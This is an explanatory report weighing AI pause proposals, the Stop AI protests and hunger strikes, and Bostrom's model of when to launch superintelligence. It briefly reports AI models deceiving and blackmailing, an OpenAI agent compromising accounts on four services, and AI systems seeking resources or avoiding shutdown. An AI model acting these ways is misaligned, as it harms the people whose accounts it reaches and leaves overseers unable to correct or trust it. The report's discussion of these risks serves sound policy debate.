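PauseAI does not consider current models a threat to human existence, and it thinks most of the next ones probably won't be either. It would therefore forbid some models that it expects to be harmless, and people would lose whatever good those models could have done. It would do this because it believes companies that keep building more powerful systems will eventually build a dangerous one. Nobody can say in advance which one that will be, so a ban that waited for the dangerous model might come too late.

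In 2024, PauseAI proposed an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, to approve large training runs and new model releases. The agency would track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI suggests requiring approval for training runs starting at a billion parameters, a tiny size given that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. The approval rule is not limited to general models, so a company training a medium-sized medical model might need permission even though the ban would not apply to it.

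In February 2025 PauseAI dropped the reference to GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The new wording makes sense now that many models have overtaken GPT-4, but it sets no threshold for which systems are too powerful.

The pause would end when developers know how to build provably safe AI and the public can control it democratically. In an April 2026 version of the proposal, PauseAI would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system that is already safe, for example because they object to its instructions or values. PauseAI argues that a superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to control. That is a serious worry, but with a veto, solving alignment might not be enough to make the cures available, and negotiations could add years to the wait.

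### Tegmark's test of control

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder. In October 2024 he answered Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with *The Hopium Wars*, which is mainly about the essay's geopolitics. Amodei wanted an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop powerful AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it.

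Tegmark thinks that if the United States races, China will race too, and both will neglect safety. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he calls this one a suicide race because both countries lose everything if either builds an AGI that nobody can control. His argument depends on AGI arriving before anyone learns to control it, which he thinks is very likely after working on AI safety at MIT since 2017. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He acknowledges that Amodei also believes AI could escape human control but expects to avoid it.

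Tegmark would have countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI instead. He defines this as AI that we can control and that helps us achieve specific goals. Although people often use the term for narrow AI, his definition would include a general model if people could control it. AGI, like an unapproved drug, would have to wait until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. He points out that approving a nuclear reactor already requires a figure for meltdown risk, which he says is currently below 0.0001 percent a year. For a technology as dangerous as AGI, he would apply the standard to development as well as to sale.

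The comparison with drugs makes companies responsible for proving that their product is safe, which seems right when the product could kill everyone. But a drug company can run trials on a few thousand volunteers and count the side effects. Nobody knows how to produce a comparable number for an AGI, so for now Tegmark's approval process would work as a ban. He argues that the prospect of great profits would give companies a strong incentive to solve the problem, and that if beneficial AGI takes "another couple of decades", it will be worth the wait. Yet he writes that there is "no end in sight" to the difficulty of controlling AGI, which suggests that the wait could be much longer.

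His definition might also exclude some AI that people already use. Amodei says researchers have seen models deceive and blackmail, so today's best general models may not be under control in Tegmark's sense.

Tegmark says tool AI can do almost everything people are excited to use AI for, including medicine, safer roads, cleaner energy and personalised education. AlphaFold is a real achievement, but much of the rest of his list is still a forecast, like Amodei's list of cures. Tegmark doesn't estimate how many diseases tools could cure or how soon.

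### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, another physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, draws the line in much more detail. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system can carry out long tasks with little supervision, a general one can handle many kinds of task, and an intelligent one performs at the level of a human expert. Self-driving cars are autonomous, GPT-4 is general and AlphaFold is intelligent, but none of them is strong in all three ways, as humans are.

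Aguirre would regulate AI more strictly as it combines more of these properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
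| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| Above the computing cap | Ban until an international agreement lifts the cap | The same ban |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm those systems did, even if nobody had been negligent. Aguirre hopes this would lead companies to leave out at least one of the properties.

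The computing cap is a backstop against superintelligence. Aguirre sets it at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running it. The training cap is 100 times the threshold in PauseAI's 2024 proposal and, by the estimate he cites, about 50 times what training GPT-4 took. No company had trained a model that large when he wrote, so the cap left room for general models to improve.

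Aguirre acknowledges that immortality and cures for all diseases would take longer under his plan, and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacenter is unnecessary, because the world already has millions of talented people whose work better tools could speed up. Waiting also has option value because it keeps the choice open until more is known. If AGI turns out to offer something that tools cannot, humanity can still build it after learning how to do so safely, and Aguirre says "almost everyone" would then share in the rewards. That would exclude people who die during the wait, and over two decades there could be a great many.

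Good tools would reduce that number. The limit of about 14 years for a halt at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe applies only if nothing else would save the people frontier AI could have saved. If narrow tools could save half of them, the limit would rise to about 28 years.

Neither Aguirre nor Tegmark estimates what the real fraction would be. Aguirre quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at Google DeepMind, as saying that models like GPT-4 were enough to power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". That is encouraging, but an opinion about growth is little evidence about cures.

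Michaël Trazzi, who organised the march on the laboratories in March 2026, said that month that companies could turn to medical AI if the United States and China stopped building more dangerous models, according to the technology news site Decrypt. Aguirre likewise expects companies under a cap to spend their money on smaller, more specialised systems. Some probably would, but he also explains that they prefer general AI because it lets them sell to every industry at once. A model that does one medical task has a much smaller market. Governments might have to pay for some of this work, and Aguirre does propose a national programme of scientific research using AI.

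### Whether usefulness needs generality

The most serious objection to keeping only the tools is that AI becomes more useful as it becomes more general and more autonomous. Amodei's virtual biologist would be strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. Amodei expects most of the benefit to come from systems like it, so in his view Aguirre's proposal would postpone most of the benefit.

Even a job that seems narrow can require broad knowledge. Aguirre himself gives the example of driving, where a small model does fairly well but needs an extensive understanding of the world to be reliable enough for the road. Much of medicine may be similar, since a doctor choosing a treatment has to consider far more than one scan.

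Aguirre also concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to increase the others. It may be difficult, for example, to build a very capable general model that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training some models to be poor at planning ahead, or building "oracles" that answer questions other than those about what to do. Developers could also combine several limited AI systems with ordinary software, so that people can follow what each part is doing. The combined system would be general and capable without any single part being close to AGI.

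These designs could work, but they would be somewhat less useful. A doctor often wants to know what to do next, which is the kind of question an oracle would avoid. If the oracle did answer, someone could make it part of an autonomous system by writing a short program that sent its instructions to a laboratory robot, reported the results back and asked for the next step.

Aguirre closes this loophole by counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. But then most highly capable general models would probably count as autonomous, so few would qualify as the smart, general and passive AI from which he expects "huge utility". Some existing models may already be smart, general and autonomous. OpenAI's leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI in 2026. If they are right, Aguirre's rules would restrict products already on sale.

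The line is much firmer for narrow scientific tools. Aguirre says AlphaFold needed a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. His cap is therefore about five million times what AlphaFold used, and governments could lower it a thousandfold without affecting a tool of that size. This makes the objection weak against the claim that a pause could spare AlphaFold and its successors, though it is strongest against the claim that tools can replace an automated scientist. Narrow AI can still be dangerous, and Aguirre would consider stricter rules for an expert virology model even if it were narrow and passive.

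### Holding the line for years

A limit on computing power also becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train models with less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years developers could do with 10^27 operations what would have taken nearly 10^29 at the start. He admits that the cap might not be useful for long, and would let an international agency lower it.

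MIRI's researchers face the same problem. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a treaty that would combine computing limits with a ban on dangerous research. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that new methods could make it less effective. One contributor to the discussion of *Is pausing AI possible* was more pessimistic, and guessed that a strict computing limit would only slow progress, by a factor of two to four.

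Better chips create another danger. *Pausing AI development might go wrong*, by PauseAI, describes it by quoting one of the group's critics, the AI researcher Nora Belrose. If the computing power a dollar buys continues to double every 2.5 years, it will grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Companies could use all of it as soon as a pause ended, and AI could suddenly become far more capable. This is known as a hardware overhang. PauseAI calls it a serious concern but also sees strong arguments that it is unlikely. The group wants to pause the relevant improvements in chips, and in its 2024 proposal it would also consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods.

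These measures would make a pause last longer, but they would also slow the development of useful tools, because cheaper chips and better training methods help hospitals as well as frontier laboratories. A pause of two or three years could probably leave narrow AI almost untouched, but one lasting several decades might not.

Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* also warns that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause could lead to permanent tyranny. Aguirre thinks enforcement could be fairly unobtrusive, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and inspectors would need to see how much computing a company used, but not its models or data. That is a good answer for the first few years, but he concedes that the limits would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips improved, and eventually perhaps to single chips.

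Some people who fear superintelligence would rather slow AI development than stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors proposes a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and reveal everything except the models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that outsiders could check their work. The companies and their inspectors would have to recognise a dangerous system in time, though governments would not have to decide in advance which systems count as tools. Aguirre thinks it is risky to build a system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe, because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone else may try to steal it.

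## Stop AI and the hunger strikes outside Anthropic

PauseAI keeps to lawful marches and lobbying, but other opponents of the laboratories have chained doors shut, gone to jail and stopped eating. They argue that nobody has the right to put everyone's life at risk, however much good might come of it. Most of them say little about cures, and they rarely argue that the benefits of AI would be small. Their argument is simpler than PauseAI's because it doesn't require an estimate of what narrow tools could do, but it offers nothing to patients who are dying now.

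### The blockade of OpenAI

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI gathered outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Reichstadter, who was still one of the group's leaders, locked a steel chain through the handles of the front doors, then sat down in front of them with several others. KQED, a public broadcaster, recorded Sam Kirchner, the other founder, saying through a bullhorn that the company "should not exist" if it was trying to build something its own leaders admitted could kill everyone. It also recorded Reichstadter claiming a "right of necessity" to take non-violent action against an imminent threat to people's lives.

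According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the police issued citations and cut the chain.

Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, with trespassing and other misdemeanours over their protests at OpenAI. The three admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial to publicise their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury had to consider whether AI might cause human extinction. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A judge quashed the subpoena the following month.

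Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) explained that her lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The laboratories similarly argue that a great good can justify something that would normally be wrong, but they want to excuse a risk to everyone rather than a few hours of trespassing.

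Courts usually also ask whether the danger was imminent, whether the defendant had a lawful alternative, and whether the crime could have helped avert the danger. Kaufmyn had told reporters that there was a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", which would make the danger fairly imminent. But she and the others blocked the doors on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so they can hardly have delayed its work. Any good they did had to come through publicity, which they could have sought lawfully by protesting on the pavement.

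The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, even though Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who has long warned about the technology, had testified for the defence. The judge then dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds, Kaufmyn's lawyer told Gazetteer SF in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service.

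Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". But the jury had to decide whether she had broken the law, and it could convict her while agreeing with what she said about AI. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would be evidence of how large the risk from AI is.

Democracy Now! interviewed her in jail for *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* and described her as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of AI. That seems right only if it means imprisoned after a conviction, because Reichstadter had spent at least a night in the same jail in December 2025, after police arrested him for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn said on the programme that technology executives knowingly put humanity at risk because they expect to be "uploaded and made immortal". She gave no evidence for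 this, and it does not fit what Amodei says about his father and other patients.

Connor Leahy, a guest on the same programme, had a better answer to the promise of cures. He is the US executive director of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the dangers of AI. As a teenager he thought that if he could work out how intelligence works, he could automate science and cure every disease. He soon realised that anything powerful enough to do that would also be very dangerous, because nobody would know how to control it. If Leahy is right, the laboratories cannot treat the benefits and the risk separately, because the more Amodei expects from his country of geniuses, the more powerful it would have to be and the harder it would be to control. The argument is much weaker against narrow AI such as AlphaFold.

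Kirchner did not stand trial with Kaufmyn. In November 2025 Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities believed came from him. He missed a court hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, his former colleagues still had not seen him. Kaufmyn pleaded with him at a press conference to get in touch.

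Stop AI warned the public about its own founder, which suggests that its commitment to non-violence is sincere. But that commitment does not follow from the argument from necessity. If everyone may die within three years, many lesser harms could look justified, including some far worse than chaining a door shut. Protesters who make this argument need a separate reason to refuse violence, such as that it is wrong in itself or that it would turn the public against them.

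### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

Reichstadter began his fast on 1 September 2025 and took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. "We are in an emergency," he wrote two days later. "Let us act as if this emergency is real." He had already fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. He had since left his two teenage children in Miami to campaign against AI in California, and he told KQED that he was away from them because he wanted them to have a future.

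The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that the hunger striker gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting about the dangers of AI. He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to help halt the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

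Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop first, without waiting for its rivals, but he did not think this would end the danger. He also demanded negotiations, and wanted the company to use its money and influence to get everyone else to stop.

On the ninth day he told Futurism that "none of these companies have a right" to do what they were doing, which he described as "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* quoted the remark again the following March. Amodei cannot answer the word "consciously" by saying he was unaware of the risk, because he signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

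This argument does not depend on a high estimate of the risk. Reichstadter could object just as strongly if the chance of catastrophe were 5 percent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the same people die either way only if catastrophe is nearly certain. Larger benefits would not answer his objection either. A drug company may not test a promising drug on people who have refused to take part, even if it expects the drug to save far more people than the trial could harm.

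But people impose risks on one another all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and few of us think that driving violates their rights. If every risk needed the permission of everyone exposed to it, hardly anyone could do anything. Reichstadter therefore needs to explain why this risk is different. He could reasonably point out that drivers follow public rules, carry insurance and cannot kill everyone at once, whereas no legislature has ever approved a chance of human extinction. Whether a legislature could consent to one on everybody's behalf is a further question.

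Amodei would probably reply that Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely, because less careful companies would otherwise lead. If so, Reichstadter's children are safer with Anthropic in the race, and it is odd to say that Anthropic is endangering them. But this may not be true, since Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI helped start the competition he now says nobody can leave. Even if it is true, people disagree about excuses of this kind. A factory owner who pollutes a river may be right that a dirtier factory would have replaced his, and the people downstream may still think he has wronged them.

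In his essays, Amodei gives reasons to think that the odds are good and that others would build the technology anyway, but he does not really explain why he is entitled to take the risk, so Reichstadter's question was fair. Anthropic did not respond publicly, and Amodei never met him. Reichstadter also hoped to reach Anthropic's staff. He retold the story of Sodom, in which God agrees to spare the city if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and said he wanted to see whether there were ten people of integrity at Anthropic.

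He stopped after 30 days and later told Gazetteer SF that his "body was beginning to shut down". In his closing statement, which Morgan quotes, he called the companies' work a "malignant conspiracy" that flourished under the protection of corrupt and inept governments. By then he was blaming governments as well as Anthropic, and Stop AI has made a similar shift. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said the group was turning to City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

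### A smaller request in London

A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi started his own fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi said in his opening statement that he was there to support Reichstadter, and called on DeepMind's managers and staff to do everything in their power to stop the race. Denys Sheremet soon joined him. In his statement, Sheremet warned of "uncontrollable AI systems that can do anything humans can do" and pointed out that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement too.

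Trazzi asked less of Hassabis than Reichstadter asked of Amodei. He wanted Hassabis to commit to halting development if the other companies did the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for something that would make the world better but that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks".

A company that builds AI only because its rivals would do so anyway has no obvious reason to refuse Trazzi's request. But a company that thinks the cures AI could bring are worth the gamble does, because they would come later if every laboratory stopped, and on that view the world would be worse off. An executive who refused after thinking it over would therefore show the public that he was really relying on the argument from benefits.

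DeepMind did not respond publicly to the protest, and its silence is hard to interpret. Trazzi wrote on X that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter, and he assumed Hassabis had read it. He later said that some DeepMind employees had supported the strike inside the company. Hassabis made no commitment at the time, though he later spoke favourably of a pause if everyone joined it.

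Trazzi stopped less than two weeks after Reichstadter began. He had fainted, and two doctors advised him to eat. Sheremet continued for a time and compared notes with Reichstadter by video call.

### From the marches to Anthropic's listing

Trazzi later adopted the same request as the demand of Stop the AI Race. In March 2026, nearly 200 people joined the group's march, including Reichstadter, former technology workers and members of PauseAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Another march in July drew about 400 people, twice as many, but that was still a tiny turnout for a movement that hopes to persuade politicians that voters support it.

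Trazzi told reporters in March that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could lead to human extinction, and that the heads of the laboratories said the risk was real. Futurism reported that the marchers wanted Amodei to commit publicly to pausing, but left out the condition that the other laboratories pause too. Anyone who knew of the march only from such a report would have thought the protesters wanted Anthropic to stop alone, and might have dismissed them for it.

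People protested in several places on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. Four days later, another hunger strike began outside the company's headquarters.

### Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, used the slogan that Anthropic should "stop doing RSI". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means using AI to build better AI, which then builds something better still. The worry is that the process could move too fast for people to check each new system before it produces the next. Anthropic raised a similar concern in June 2026, when it said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher and acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

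Callender listed eight conditions and said he would end his fast if any one of them was met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes all eight.

| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Every Anthropic product carries a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty | Anthropic |
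| Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement at home | Governments |
| Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
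| His health falls below limits he has set | Nobody, by choice |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody, by choice |

Some of the conditions would be much harder for Anthropic to meet than others. Halting all its work would almost certainly destroy the business, while issuing a warning would cause some embarrassment and perhaps lose it some sales. Because meeting any one condition is enough, Callender was in effect asking for the warning, and he would have gone home while Anthropic continued to train new models. His fast therefore didn't conflict with the argument from benefits, since a company can believe that AI will cure cancer and still tell its customers that AI might kill them.

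Anthropic had already told its investors that the end of humanity was a risk, and it is hard to see why it should tell customers less. Beyond the headline, Callender wanted the warning to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and how long researchers had been discussing human extinction. It would also direct users to the incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including Hugging Face.

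Still, the label would work more like a political notice than a safety warning. A cigarette packet warns the buyer about the cigarettes inside it, but someone who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet is in no danger from the answer. The catastrophe that Callender fears would come from a later and more powerful system. People might also quickly stop noticing a message they saw every day, but millions would at least learn about a risk that the company's own leaders accept.

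Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several other people skipped their Thanksgiving meal in solidarity, according to Davis (2026), *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*. Callender also urged Californians to call the governor's office and ask for a special session of the legislature. He said that he had talked to several Anthropic employees and found them sympathetic, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). This is his own account, and the employees may have been being polite to a man on hunger strike outside their office.

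The hunger striker said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more without food. Tom's Hardware took this as a threat, while InternetUA thought he wanted to spare the company embarrassment. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. If Anthropic agreed to the warning, he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

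### What a fast can prove

Reichstadter went without food for 30 days, which is good evidence that he believes what he says. His sincerity matters in this dispute because people often suspect that talk of AI killing everyone is advertising, as Leahy says of the risk ratings that the companies publish. Reichstadter had nothing to sell, so he is less open to that suspicion than an executive who warns of extinction while selling the product.

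People have starved themselves for opposing causes, and they cannot all have been right. Reichstadter's earlier fast also suggests that his willingness to go hungry reflects something about him as well as about AI. A hunger strike is not evidence of whether alignment is hard, whether testing will reveal a dangerous model in time, or how many diseases AI could cure. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent on the first day of his fast had no reason to raise that estimate by the thirtieth.

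Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the hunger strikes of September 2025. But Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial drew only one news outlet, Gazetteer SF, and about 20 supporters. Leahy thinks the main obstacle in Congress is that most people he talks to there have not heard about these dangers. If he is right, attention could be valuable even though it proves nothing, because legislators cannot weigh an argument they have never heard.

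Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share the strikers' fears. On a forum used by AI safety researchers and their supporters, one critic wrote that people with time to think should work out carefully whether a sacrifice will achieve anything before risking their lives. He thought these strikers had miscalculated, and that a community should generally assume this about members who want to sacrifice themselves. Another critic expected the strikes to reach mainly people who already agreed, and worried that praise would encourage others to copy the strikers.

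Hunger strikes endanger health, as Trazzi's fainting showed. He had argued during the strike that it was relatively safe at the lengths reached so far. Callender's decision to set his health limits in advance partly addresses this concern, if he keeps to them.

Another objection is that a hunger strike casts anyone who refuses its demand as a villain. That may be fair when the target could easily grant the demand, but Amodei believes that Anthropic would achieve nothing by stopping alone, and a hunger strike gives him no reason to change his mind. Trazzi answered that every protest implies that its target is doing something wrong. He is right, but most protests do not make the target seem responsible for whether the protester lives. The objection is weaker against Trazzi's own request and Callender's warning label, which a chief executive could have granted without leaving the AI race.

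Others on the same forums thought the critics were too quick to call the strikes useless, since nobody has strong evidence either way. Cathy Rogers, a consultant with the research group Social Change Lab, gives them some support. She said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI safety might learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics, in which some groups try to change public opinion and others press for particular measures. A hunger strike could have a place in such a movement even if it wins no concessions itself. None of the laboratories had met the strikers' demands by the tenth day of Callender's fast.

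Pho sees a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Kaufmyn similarly linked belief to action when she asked people to imagine sharing her beliefs and then asked, "what would you do?" But what people should do depends on more than how frightened they are. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, and that a hunger strike would not prevent it, has no reason to join one, so the gap does not show that most advocates doubt their own warnings.

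## The opposing case that delay costs lives

During a pause, people would keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Amodei speaks movingly of such deaths but doesn't say how much risk they would justify. Bostrom (2026) tries to work this out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and concludes that people alive today would often be better off if developers built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of killing everyone.

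### Surgery for a fatal condition

Critics of the laboratories often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, while Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, she will probably die within months. She could die during surgery, but if she survives, she gains many healthy years. Her choice depends on how dangerous the operation is, how much better her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will be available soon.

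Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone else alive now will die within a few decades. He thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he sees danger in waiting as well as in going ahead.

The comparison to a terminal illness fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Each of us will die, but humanity has no such illness, and our descendants could live on for a very long time. Bostrom leaves them out by adopting a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the eight billion people now alive. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for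 Superintelligence*, he says he left that analysis for later and might never do it.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year and could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if:

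(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. Bostrom later said in an online discussion that he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk were very high.

A smaller benefit justifies much less risk. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. If lifespans reached about 150 years, as Amodei expects, an average person with 40 years left today would have about 117, and the limit would be 66 percent.

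Even 33 percent is far above the median estimate of 5 percent among AI researchers, so the model is a serious challenge to the permanent ban that Stop AI wants. Someone who cares only about people now alive and thinks the risk is 5 percent has a strong reason to oppose such a ban. But PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that humanity might build superintelligence later, so comparing building it now with never building it doesn't rebut their position.

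### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore supposes that safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fraction k each year. In his model, people die at a yearly rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Waiting makes sense as long as the extra safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting another year would lower it by about 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people would die, since m₀ is 1/40, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway. The delay therefore adds only about 1.25 percentage points of deaths, so it is better to wait. If the risk were 10 percent, another year would lower it by 1 point but add 2.25 points of deaths, so it would be better to launch.

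The gain and the cost are equal when the risk reaches:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and k at 10 percent, this comes to about 19 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about 9.5 years to fall to that level. The paper gives 9.4 years and a slightly lower launch point, 18.6 percent, because Bostrom treats the 10 percent as the total fall over a year and not as a continuous rate.

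One of his published results looks wrong. He gives a wait of 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the same as for one that starts at 80 percent, but his formula gives about 31 years for the 95 percent case. The mistake doesn't affect his main conclusions.

The best length of delay depends heavily on how fast safety improves. Starting from a 50 percent risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is 1.7 years if research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, because the risk soon becomes small. If research cuts it by only 1 percent a year, he would launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. He tries many rates without estimating the real one.

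Once the benefit is large, increasing it further has little effect on how long to wait. If launching now carried a 50 percent risk, the best delay would be less than four months shorter if people could live for a million years instead of 1,400. With benefits that large, people mainly want the best chance of living to receive them, and both an earlier launch and a safer one improve that chance. So the laboratories cannot justify hurrying just by describing how great the benefits would be.

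Smaller benefits justify a longer wait. Using Amodei's figure of a 150-year lifespan, the wait would rise from 9.5 years to about 13. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the wait would be about 20 years.

### What people value

People may also care less about years in the distant future than about the next few, which economists call discounting. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year. In the choice between now and never, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years, and the ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Such a large drop from a fairly ordinary discount rate suggests that the 97 percent figure shouldn't carry much weight.

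He also considers that life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, and that people might value each extra year less than the one before. The table gives his best waiting times when safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

| What people value | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
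| Later years less, at 3 percent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with life ten times as good after launch | Launch at once | 4.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Life twice as good, but each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

All five versions favour an immediate launch at a starting risk of 5 percent, and none does at 50 percent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's person-affecting view could therefore still support a pause of several years if they think the danger is high and that research can reduce it fairly quickly.

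Individuals also differ widely from these averages. Someone with eight years left to live would accept a launch at a risk of about 55 percent under the basic rule, while a healthy teenager would want to wait much longer. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He thinks governments should move faster if they give extra weight to the worst off, as some philosophers recommend.

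Bostrom suspects that the illness and loneliness of old age today are the main reason people believe a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't measure how much danger they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

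### Too many deaths

Bostrom's timing model makes waiting look deadlier than it is. Its annual death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day, among about 8.3 billion people, amount to only about 0.75 percent a year. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will not die for decades.

The model's estimate that people have 40 years left to live is reasonable for comparing developing AI now with never developing it. But for a ten-year pause, the model predicts roughly three times too many deaths.

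If 0.75 percent of people died each year, the same rule would allow a launch once the risk fell to about 6 percent, instead of 19 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait would be about 21 years instead of 9.5. The correct wait is probably a little shorter than 21 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

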